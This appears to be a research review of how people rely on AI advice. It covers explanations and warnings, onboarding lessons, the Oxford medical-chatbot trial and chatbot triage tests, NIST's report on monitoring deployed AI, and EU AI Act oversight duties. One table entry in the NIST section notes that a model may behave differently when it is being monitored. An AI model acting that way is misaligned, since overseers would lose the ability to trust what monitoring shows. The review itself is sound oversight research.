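| | Overall answer only | Overall answer and its parts |
|---|---|---|
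| Followed the AI when it was right | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Overrode the AI when it was wrong | 41.9% | 35.8% |

When the parts agreed, seeing them made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. In these cases, people overrode 25.0% of the wrong answers if they saw the parts, compared with 37.5% if they didn't. Seeing the parts made almost no difference when they disagreed.

Participants seem to have treated agreement between the two parts as confirmation, although both came from the same model and could share its mistakes. Agreement wasn't a sign that the answer was right in this experiment, but participants couldn't know this because they never learned whether their decisions were right. In a real product, agreement may well be such a sign.

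Explanations helped slightly more. People who got them followed right answers more often (74.6% compared with 69.9%) and overrode wrong ones about as often (37.7% compared with 40.0%). Accuracy was highest among people who saw both explanations and parts (66.9%) and lowest among those who saw neither (61.8%). All the groups would have done better by always following the AI. Much of the improvement came from people following a fairly reliable AI more often, and following a less reliable one more often could lower accuracy.

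This display and the satellite and bird warnings all concern possible confusion in the AI, but only the warnings included how often that confusion led to errors. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the parts only when they disagree, and telling people what the disagreement means for the answer's reliability.

### Training people before they start

Warning people about individual items requires software that recognises the weak cases during use. The alternative is to teach people about those cases beforehand. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, had earlier tried teaching by example. They showed people cases from groups where the AI was unusually good or bad and asked them to describe each group in their own words. Only half described the groups accurately, and those people did significantly better afterwards.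 The researchers therefore built IntegrAI, a method that finds the groups and describes them automatically.

In the main test, people judged whether blurred photographs taken from a car contained a traffic light. First, 25 people labelled photographs with and without an AI's help. This showed where people were right, where the AI was right and when people tended to use its answer.

The software then turned each photograph into an embedding, so that similar pictures lay close together. It searched for regions in which people would make fewer errors by following a simple rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", than by following their usual habits. The gain from a rule is

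*G* = errors people make by habit − errors they would make by following the rule

Suppose a region contains 50 photographs of motorways at night. People who follow their habits get 15 wrong, the AI gets 8 wrong, and people working without it get 12 wrong. The gain is 7 for "use the AI" and 3 for "ignore the AI", so the software chooses the first rule.

Each region has a centre, a radius, and weights that determine how much each number in the embedding counts. The software adjusts these to increase the gain, while penalising regions that are too small to matter, too large to describe, or too mixed for one rule to suit most of the photographs. It then looks for another region, counting only the errors that the earlier rules would not prevent.

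Next, a language model reads captions of photographs inside and outside the region and describes the difference. To find exceptions, the software picks the photograph outside the region that best fits the description and the one inside that fits it worst. It adds both to the examples and prompts the model for a new description. In one case, the first description mentioned motorways at night but not that the roads were empty. The model added that detail after the software included a photograph of a busy city street in the examples.

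Each lesson began with a photograph from one region. The person labelled it and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then read the description and the rule, saw how accurate people and the AI were on such photographs, and could look through more examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons with about 50 people in each group, who labelled 20 photographs per condition:

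| | Traffic-light accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% |
| People with the AI, after lessons | 82.6% |
| People with the AI, after simpler lessons without descriptions | 80.4% |
| People with the AI, with rules shown during the task but no lessons | 81.4% |
| People with the AI, after lessons and with rules shown during the task | 79.9% |

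Only the full lessons on their own led to significantly better results than using the AI without lessons (p = .042 after a correction for multiple tests). The people without lessons had also read a card giving the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on several kinds of photograph, so the card was not enough by itself. For example, it listed the AI's accuracy as 62% on photographs with one to four traffic lights and 86% on those with none, which is hard to use when the task is to find out whether there is a traffic light.

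The method did not help in a second test, where people answered multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy averaged 75.0% without lessons and 74.4% with them. Showing the rules during the task, without lessons, appeared to reduce accuracy to 69.8%, though the drop was not significant after the correction. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 was much better than people at these questions, and that its explanations sometimes expressed uncertainty, which already gave people a reason to be careful.

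*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) proposes similar training for clinicians. They would practise on a chosen set of the AI's failures, see how small changes to a case can reverse its answer, and get a card listing when to trust the AI, when to double-check it and when not to use it. Lee wants trainers to judge its success by what clinicians do, for example how often they abandon a correct diagnosis after seeing wrong advice. The paper proposes a framework but reports no trial, so it doesn't show whether such training improves clinicians' decisions.

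### When each kind of information helped

| Information | What the user learns | When it helped | When it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of one answer | How the AI reached it | With used cars, people followed more right answers | In many earlier experiments, people also followed more wrong answers |
| Overall accuracy | How often the AI is right | It made people more willing to follow the AI's income predictions | It did not significantly improve their scores |
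| Confidence in one answer | How sure the AI is | With income predictions, when low confidence accompanied a wrong answer | When the AI was confidently wrong; when fact-checkers saw it with a verdict |
| Accuracy on similar cases | How often the AI is right about cases like this one | With income predictions, about as much as confidence | When the figure was high but the answer was wrong |
| Behaviour description | Which kinds of input the AI gets wrong | With woodpeckers, where people knew what to answer instead | With fake reviews, where people did not use the warnings well, and satellite images, where they didn't need them |
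| Lessons with examples and rules | When to use the AI and when to ignore it | With traffic lights, where people and the AI were about equally good | With exam questions, where the AI was much better than people |
| Advice in parts | What each source of data suggests | With used cars, people followed more right answers | When agreement between the parts made wrong answers more convincing |
| Evidence without a verdict | What the AI found, but not its conclusion | With uncertain facts and less practised fact-checkers | After the fact-checkers had gained experience |

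## Chatbots used by the public: why a model's own score does not predict its users' results

In most of the experiments on warnings and training, researchers chose the AI's inputs, and participants only had to decide what to do with its answers. People who ask a chatbot about a headache also have to decide what to tell it. They may leave out the detail that matters most, and they may have to choose among several possible causes in the reply. Testing the chatbot on its own does not measure either problem.

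### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them to respond as if they had fallen ill at home. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The scenarios also described the patient's habits and medical history, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

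The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a control group or to one of three large language models (LLMs): GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. People in the control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Everyone picked a level of care and named the conditions they had considered, and each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models.

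| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using other sources | At most 48% | No significant difference from chatbot users |

The chatbots did not help. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which is the source of the 48% figure. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

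The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as right if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so longer answers had more chances to be right, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Participants were also paid £2.25 to play a part, and someone in real pain might ask more questions or panic. But the control group worked under the same rules for the same pay, so neither point explains why people with a chatbot did worse than people with a search engine.

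### Where the information was lost

Participants did not give the chatbots all of the information. In these conversations, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition 65.7% of the time, Llama 3 67.0% and Command R+ 73.2%. The average was about 69%, compared with 95% when the models were given the whole scenario. Command R+ scored lowest when tested alone and highest in conversation, though the differences between the models in conversation are small enough to be due to chance.

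Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never added more. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour but not where the pain was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, but with those details it would probably have suggested gallstones.

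The newspaper attributes about half of the mistakes to user error, which seems harsh. Patients often can't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors interview them. The chatbots also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Another chatbot recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

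An even larger loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a right answer. Relevant conditions came up in about 69% of conversations but in fewer than 35% of participants' final answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right, compared with 38.7% of the conditions that participants then listed. Participants therefore chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

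### Could a cheaper test have predicted the result?

Trials with hundreds of people are slow, so developers usually rely on exam questions or simulated users. Bean and colleagues tried both. They took 236 multiple-choice questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly reached the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well their users did. On some topics, a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%.

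In the other test, GPT-4o played the patient. It received a scenario, instructions to behave like someone with no medical knowledge, and one of the three models to consult. In 300 such conversations, the simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the real participants' rates.

The simulated patients were also too much alike. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. When simulated patients scored 10 percentage points higher on choosing the level of care, real people using the same model scored only about 2 to 3 points higher. The two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated. A language model pretending to know no medicine probably still writes clearer and fuller descriptions than most patients.

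An exam can still show that a model lacks medical knowledge. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), by Google staff and two outside researchers, calls closed-question tests a necessary starting point but insufficient for judging real-world performance.

### What has changed with newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Google's Gemini scored 97.4% on questions from the US medical licensing exam. But the models' lack of knowledge was not what limited users in 2024. Given the full scenario, the models in the study already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, so a perfect model could have scored only about 5 points higher.

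The closest repeat of the trial is *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which ended in July 2025 and involved 6,360 people. It compared a search engine with two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. People in the chatbot group answered each question unaided and then again after using the model, according to Veeva's listing of the trial. This design can show whether using a chatbot leads people to abandon right answers as well as wrong ones.

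In *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, written for Gavi, one of the Oxford researchers answers the complaint about old models by citing studies of newer ones that suggest the same problems remain. Tests of newer models without human users partly support this reply. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, ten times each. The best model was right 78% of the time, and newer models were no better overall.

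OpenAI launched a health product, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. According to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the product's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but told people with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. Its advice on borderline cases often became less urgent when the case description included friends or relatives playing down the symptoms.

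Triage scores depend heavily on how researchers present a case. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found that six recent models gave acceptable advice on 81.8% of 60 published cases in their original form. When the researchers used more natural wording, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 82.5% on cases with objective data and 65.8% on cases with only symptoms, which are usually all that people at home can report.

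Recent models also seem weaker at getting information from a patient than at using it. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), most models did about as well as doctors on ordinary written cases. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) had models and junior doctors question a simulated patient on 60 difficult cases. The doctors reached the right diagnosis 48% of the time and the models 27%, and the doctors needed 40% fewer exchanges. Simulated patients were a poor substitute for real ones in the Oxford trial, but here the doctors and the models questioned the same simulated patient.

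The best evidence that this weakness can be reduced comes from people with real symptoms. For *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of a symptom checker built on Gemini. One version let users lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four, each with different instructions, asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and their accuracy was 27.57% higher on average. This gain came from the instructions and did not require a model with more medical knowledge.

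The researchers counted a list as accurate if its top five entries included the diagnosis the user reported getting from a health professional. Only 1,228 people reported one. The symptom checker also outperformed doctors who read the same conversations, though those doctors couldn't ask their own questions. The study measured what the software concluded, not what its users believed or did afterwards. It therefore shows how to get more information from users to the model, while the larger loss in the Oxford trial was from the model to users.

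Ordinary chatbots still tend to give advice before asking questions. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) sent ChatGPT the message "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" in July 2026. It replied with a long page about fluids, bland food and warning signs. It asked about major medical conditions only at the end, when a diabetic who had skipped an insulin dose might already have stopped reading.

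The researchers then tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four written cases. In 9 of 12 first replies, the model gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. After the researchers added an instruction to ask questions first, no reply did this. But even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked at the start about long-term illness or medication in the vomiting case. Each test ran only once, so these counts illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

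### Why a chatbot's abilities are hard to predict

Patients might supply better information if they knew what a chatbot needed, but people start with very different ideas of what a chatbot is. Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction*, asked 63 people what they expected from a chatbot before they used one to find rules on business travel. The participants' expectations contradicted each other, and whether they found the answer depended partly on how well their expectations matched the system.

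One version of the system gave a single answer to each question, and people succeeded in 35 of 62 conversations. Another led everyone through every step, and people succeeded in 26 of 56. People did best with an adaptive version, succeeding in 50 of 62. It used the person's first message to judge whether they wanted a direct answer or guidance, and asked further questions only when it needed to.

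People also judge a chatbot's abilities from the answers they have already seen. This works fairly well with human experts but less well with language models. An accountant who can explain a tax treaty can almost certainly add up a column of figures, but a language model may explain the treaty well and get the sum wrong.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan measured this kind of inference in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They told people whether someone had answered one question correctly, then asked whether that person would answer another correctly. The 18,972 judgements, across 79 tasks, followed patterns regular enough for software to predict, but language models' right and wrong answers often did not fit those patterns. Where mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people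 chose to give it, because its correct answers had led them to trust it on questions it got wrong.

Failures on easy tasks should be especially damaging if people reason this way. Anthis and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people thought a system was less accurate after it failed at something easy. In their own diagram experiment, the kind of failure did not significantly affect people's bids, but failures on simple diagrams lowered people's expectations of how useful AI would be to them more than failures on complex ones did (p = .036).

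An analysis the researchers had not planned suggested that failures on easy tasks mainly put off people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. Others may have found such failures less surprising because they had already heard that chatbots can't count the letters in a word.

### When people hand a question to an AI

People sometimes have to decide whether to let an AI answer before they see its answer, and sometimes they see the answer first and can reject it. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied both decisions at a quiz tournament in *AI, Take the Wheel*. Nine teams, with a total of 23 experienced quiz players, chose teammates from 16 AI systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

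In one part of each game, any human or AI player could interrupt a question to answer it, and a wrong interruption could lose points. Teams could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game. One AI identified a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat as Willy Wonka, with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the AI's team immediately asked to mute it.

Muting was usually a good decision. Eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have by leaving their AIs on, and they captured 79% of the points that perfect muting would have gained. But 73% of the muting decisions came too late, often after the AI had lost the team points. When teams muted an AI too early, they were almost ten questions early on average. They were learning from a few results at a time, which are a poor guide to a system whose accuracy varies by subject.

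In the other part, the team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs with explanations and confidence scores, and made a final choice. Teams with AI did better than either people or AIs alone. They failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of cases and gave up their own correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. When one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

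The good overall result was partly due to the setting. The organisers wrote questions on which people and AIs had different strengths, and the players were skilled and competitive and soon learned whether they were right. With practice, they cut their share of wrong answers in this part from 28% to 18%. A member of the public with a medical question has none of these advantages.

### Why confident and fluent answers persuade people

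When a team of quiz players and an AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence score to decide between them would have worked about as well as tossing a coin. The AIs' answers were more often right when their explanations showed sound reasoning and a correct understanding of the question, but players were swayed more by quotations and superficial similarity to the question.

The length of an answer can have the same effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People may take length as a sign of knowledge because a person who knows little about a subject usually has little to say about it, whereas a language model can write several fluent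 paragraphs on almost any subject.

A confident tone also influenced some people in the Oxford trial. When asked to justify a decision, one participant said "the AI seemed pretty confident". But detail can help users. In the quiz, explanations that cited specific clues in the question made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. Players could check those clues against the question, whereas a patient usually can't check a list of possible diseases.

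### Will better models solve the problem?

Newer models make fewer errors, as Potts and Sudhof found when they gave them old ChatGPT requests, and this is a strong reason for optimism. Results from users are encouraging too. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to several leading models beat novices without them on seven of eight sets of biology tasks, and beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. A chatbot that improves its users' results this much is clearly useful, even if they don't understand where it fails.

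However, the models alone often did better than the novices who used them, as in many of the older experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed. As models improve, more of their users will, like these novices, be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one by reading it. The novices with AI were also more confident than those without it on every task. Their extra confidence was reasonable where their results had improved, but it gave them less reason to look for the remaining errors.

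Many people don't check chatbots' answers against other sources. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, of whom 63 had used a chatbot for health information. Only 12 of the 63 had cross-checked what it told them, a lower rate than for search engines or health websites. But only 30 had followed its advice, also a lower rate, so some may not have checked because they didn't plan to act on the answer.

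Marvin's players learned where it failed by making mistakes, and people get less of that practice when errors are rarer. A user encounters about ten errors in 50 answers if an AI is wrong a fifth of the time, but needs about 500 answers to encounter ten if it is wrong once in 50. The user will learn from these errors only if someone points them out, and the analysis of ChatGPT logs suggests that many pass without comment. Warnings about weak areas could replace some of this experience, but the developer has to find those areas first, and a chatbot that can discuss anything has many areas to check.

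These effects don't necessarily outweigh the benefit of fewer errors. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 20 answers in 100 and its users catch half of those errors, so they accept ten wrong answers. A later version is wrong on four in 100, and its users, now out of practice, catch almost none, so they accept about four. If the new error rate is lower than the rate at which users previously accepted wrong answers, they will accept fewer wrong answers even if they stop checking. They could still be worse off if the remaining errors were much more serious, for example if the chatbot handled colds perfectly but missed the rare emergency.

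That calculation also assumes that the chatbot receives a full question and that the user takes in the answer. In the Oxford trial, people often failed at one of these steps, and a lower error rate on complete questions would not have fixed either problem. The Fitbit study shows that a chatbot can get better information by interviewing its users. Researchers still have to test with real people whether users would then pick the right condition from the chatbot's list and go to hospital when they should.

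## What governments ask for: monitoring after release and instructions that state limits

NIST, the US standards agency, has published a report on how hard it is to monitor AI systems after release. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to monitor certain systems and tell their customers about the systems' limits.

### The American report

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025 for federal staff, academics, companies and other outside experts. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, put the total at over 250 participants, although their attendance figures for the three workshops add up to 216. They also reviewed 87 papers. They sorted what they heard and read into six kinds of monitoring, and listed the problems specific to each:

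| Kind of monitoring | Question | Problems listed | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | 5 | Developers lack reliable right answers to check outputs against |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | 2 | Records are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | 6 | Users ignore requests for feedback |
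| Security | Can the system withstand attack and misuse? | 1 | A model may behave differently when someone is monitoring it |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | 2 | Policies are complex and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | 3 | Harm spread over thousands of people may not show up in any single case |

Human factors has the longest list. It also made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the material from the papers, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected it. But their method may have exaggerated the gap. They searched for phrases such as "AI post-deployment monitoring" and followed citations, so they could easily have missed experiments on how people rely on AI, which psychologists seldom call monitoring.

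One of the six problems is that people and an AI system change each other. A company may retrain a model on its users' ratings, while the users change what they ask and how they read the answers. A workshop participant called the change in users "interpretive drift" and asked how to document it. Such changes can make logs misleading. For example, if people learn a chatbot is bad at arithmetic and stop giving it sums, the logs will contain fewer wrong sums even though the model hasn't improved.

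Participants also wanted to know who was using a system, since an error may matter more when the user is a child or a doctor. Developers would have to learn this without collecting identifying information. Even then, developers may not know what a user intended or how the user understood the answer.

Asking users directly is difficult. One participant said that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. Another asked how to spare users the work of checking that a model is behaving properly. *New Report*, NIST's own summary, lists the burden on users among its main open questions.

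Workshop participants also lacked basic methods. They often didn't know what to measure, how large a change should lead to action, or what to do after finding something odd. They repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies and on tracking incidents. Rao and colleagues record these requests but don't supply the guidance, and their report imposes no duties. Federal agencies' monitoring requirements come from a separate White House memorandum.

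### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work. If a hospital buys software to help decide which emergency patients to treat first, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The act's strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk.

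The provider gives the instructions to the deployer. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires them to state the system's purpose, the accuracy to expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also describe how intended use or foreseeable misuse could endanger people's health, safety or rights. For triage software, such misuse might include using it on children when the provider designed it for adults. The provider has to state how well the system works for specific groups only "when appropriate".

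The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, notice malfunctions, override it and stop it. These people must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the act's term for a tendency to rely too much on the system.

After release, the provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*. The European Commission's text of *Article 73* also requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, investigate them and take corrective action. Reports are usually due within 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of the incident, but the limit is 10 days for a death and two days for certain other cases, such as a widespread infringement.

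In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed many of these duties with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The current dates are:

| Rule | Who must act | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider | State the system's limits in the instructions | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| Article 14 | Provider | Make effective human oversight possible | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
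| Article 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign trained overseers and monitor use | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| Article 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse evidence from use | August 2, 2026, on paper |
| Article 73 | Provider | Report and investigate serious incidents | August 2, 2026, on paper |

The 2027 date covers a list of sensitive uses, and the 2028 date covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The amendments did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, but those articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define such systems start on the later dates. The duties therefore probably have little effect until then.

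Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* explains that emergency triage is on the list of sensitive uses, which suggests that the rules will apply to it from 2027. But under draft guidelines described in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, triage software may also count as a medical device, which could move the date to 2028.

If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the act covers it only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change.

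### How a hospital could lose a warning

Suppose 1,000 patients who need urgent care arrive at hospitals that use the same triage tool, and 100 of them are over 80. The tool wrongly rates 45 of the 900 younger patients (5%) and 20 of the 100 older ones (20%) as non-urgent. It recognises 93.5% of urgent cases overall, but if the instructions gave only this figure, users would not learn that the tool misses older patients four times as often as younger ones.

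The provider could discover the weakness before release by testing age groups separately. If it doesn't, it depends on the hospitals to find the problem. A nurse who sees that an elderly patient is very ill will probably override the tool, but may not record why. If the nurse accepts the low rating, staff may recognise the mistake only when the patient gets worse, perhaps on another ward.

A single hospital may also see too few cases to tell how often the tool misses older patients. A hospital with eight urgent patients over 80 in a month should expect the tool to miss one or two. But even if the tool missed only 5% of older patients, it would miss at least one of the eight in about a third of months. Someone has to combine records from many hospitals, much as a public reporting system pools complaints.

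Those records may never reach the provider. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires a hospital to monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the instructions don't mention age, the hospital may not think to compare age groups. The hospital must inform the provider "where relevant" and suspend the tool if it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk covered by the act. Managers may hesitate to conclude this about a tool that works well for nine-tenths of their urgent patients.

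The incident rules may not catch the problem either. A death would attract attention, but an extra hour's wait for each of 20 elderly patients may not look like an incident. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the act for being vague about which incidents are serious. And if the tool is a medical device, the AI Act requires reports only of incidents that breach fundamental rights, because medical device law has its own system for reporting harm to health. Staff could easily send a report to the wrong place or describe an age-related pattern as unrelated delays.

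Once the provider knows, it may want to retrain the tool immediately. After a serious incident, though, it must tell the authorities before making any change that could affect the investigation of the cause. Retraining could also introduce errors in another group, as some updates to Marvin did, and make the old instructions wrong. Article 13 requires instructions to be correct, but it doesn't say how revised instructions should reach users.

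A revised version goes to the hospital, where it may not get past the department that bought the software. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, but lets the hospital choose them. If it chooses a senior doctor who reviews monthly figures, Article 14 covers what that doctor can understand but doesn't ensure that the nurse at the desk knows about patients over 80.

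More generally, the act has required organisations since 2025 to ensure that staff who work with AI, such as the nurse, know enough about it. The 2026 amendments weakened this duty. Organisations must now take measures that "support the development" of such knowledge, but they no longer have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

A nurse who learns during training that "the tool recognises 80% of urgent cases in patients over 80" still hasn't been told what to do about it. The experiments on behaviour descriptions suggest that a warning works better when it appears with the case and offers an alternative. Whenever the tool gives an older patient a low rating, it could display a note listing particular symptoms for the nurse to check before accepting the rating.

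### People who never receive the instructions

Article 26 requires the hospital to tell patients that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. The article does not require it to tell an 85-year-old that the tool is four times as likely to miss an urgent problem in someone of that age. A patient could do little with that information in an emergency, but a relative might use it to press for a second assessment.

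Someone at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain gets even less. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* quotes the act's definition of a deployer, which excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Providers of high-risk systems write their instructions for deployers, and a general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system.

The act requires providers to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI, but knowing that ChatGPT is an AI doesn't help anyone judge which of its answers to doubt. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* give August 2, 2026 as the starting date for this requirement and related duties.

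Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks" must also report serious incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. Providers send these reports to authorities, which may act on them, but users would learn of a weakness only if the provider or an authority published it.

### Cost, privacy and doubts about written instructions

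The European Parliament and Council justified the delay largely by the cost to companies, which was higher than expected because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. Lawmakers also dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. This lets companies fit monitoring to their own organisation, but it may make their records harder to compare.

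Practitioners at the NIST workshops also said that thorough monitoring is expensive, especially if people have to check outputs, and that companies have little reason to build it unless customers will pay. One complained that organisations can take months to approve even a study exempt from the usual rules on human subjects. Others blamed a culture of moving fast in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. Smaller organisations may also lack the staff to design their own checks. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a standard process for outside specialists to follow and have tried it on two systems.

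Monitoring also conflicts with privacy. Activity logs can contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and a supplier may have promised business customers that it would keep their data private. Removing identifying details from medical data protects patients but can remove the age or diagnosis that would reveal a pattern.

The problem is worse when the affected group is an ethnic minority, because the hospital may not hold the necessary data and the law restricts the use of such data. The 2026 amendments allow deployers, as well as providers, to use this sensitive data to look for bias, but only if other data would not be enough and they delete it afterwards. The amendments do not require deployers to make this check.

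Critics also doubt that human oversight will work as lawmakers hope. A specialist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says that too many people treat it as a "panacea", although overseers often can't see how a model reached its result and don't always judge that result well. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the act divides responsibility for overreliance between providers and deployers. The provider must enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but the hospital deploying the system controls how many patients a nurse sees in an hour and whether the nurse has time to question a rating.

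A provider could therefore state the tool's accuracy correctly without changing nurses' decisions, just as telling people an AI's overall accuracy did not significantly improve their income predictions. Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 expressly requires a test of whether instructions help. A regulator might argue that Article 14 implies such a test, since it says people must be able to oversee a system "effectively". Hospitals could run one by adding the warning about patients over 80 in some departments first, then comparing how often nurses in those departments and in the others catch the tool's mistakes.
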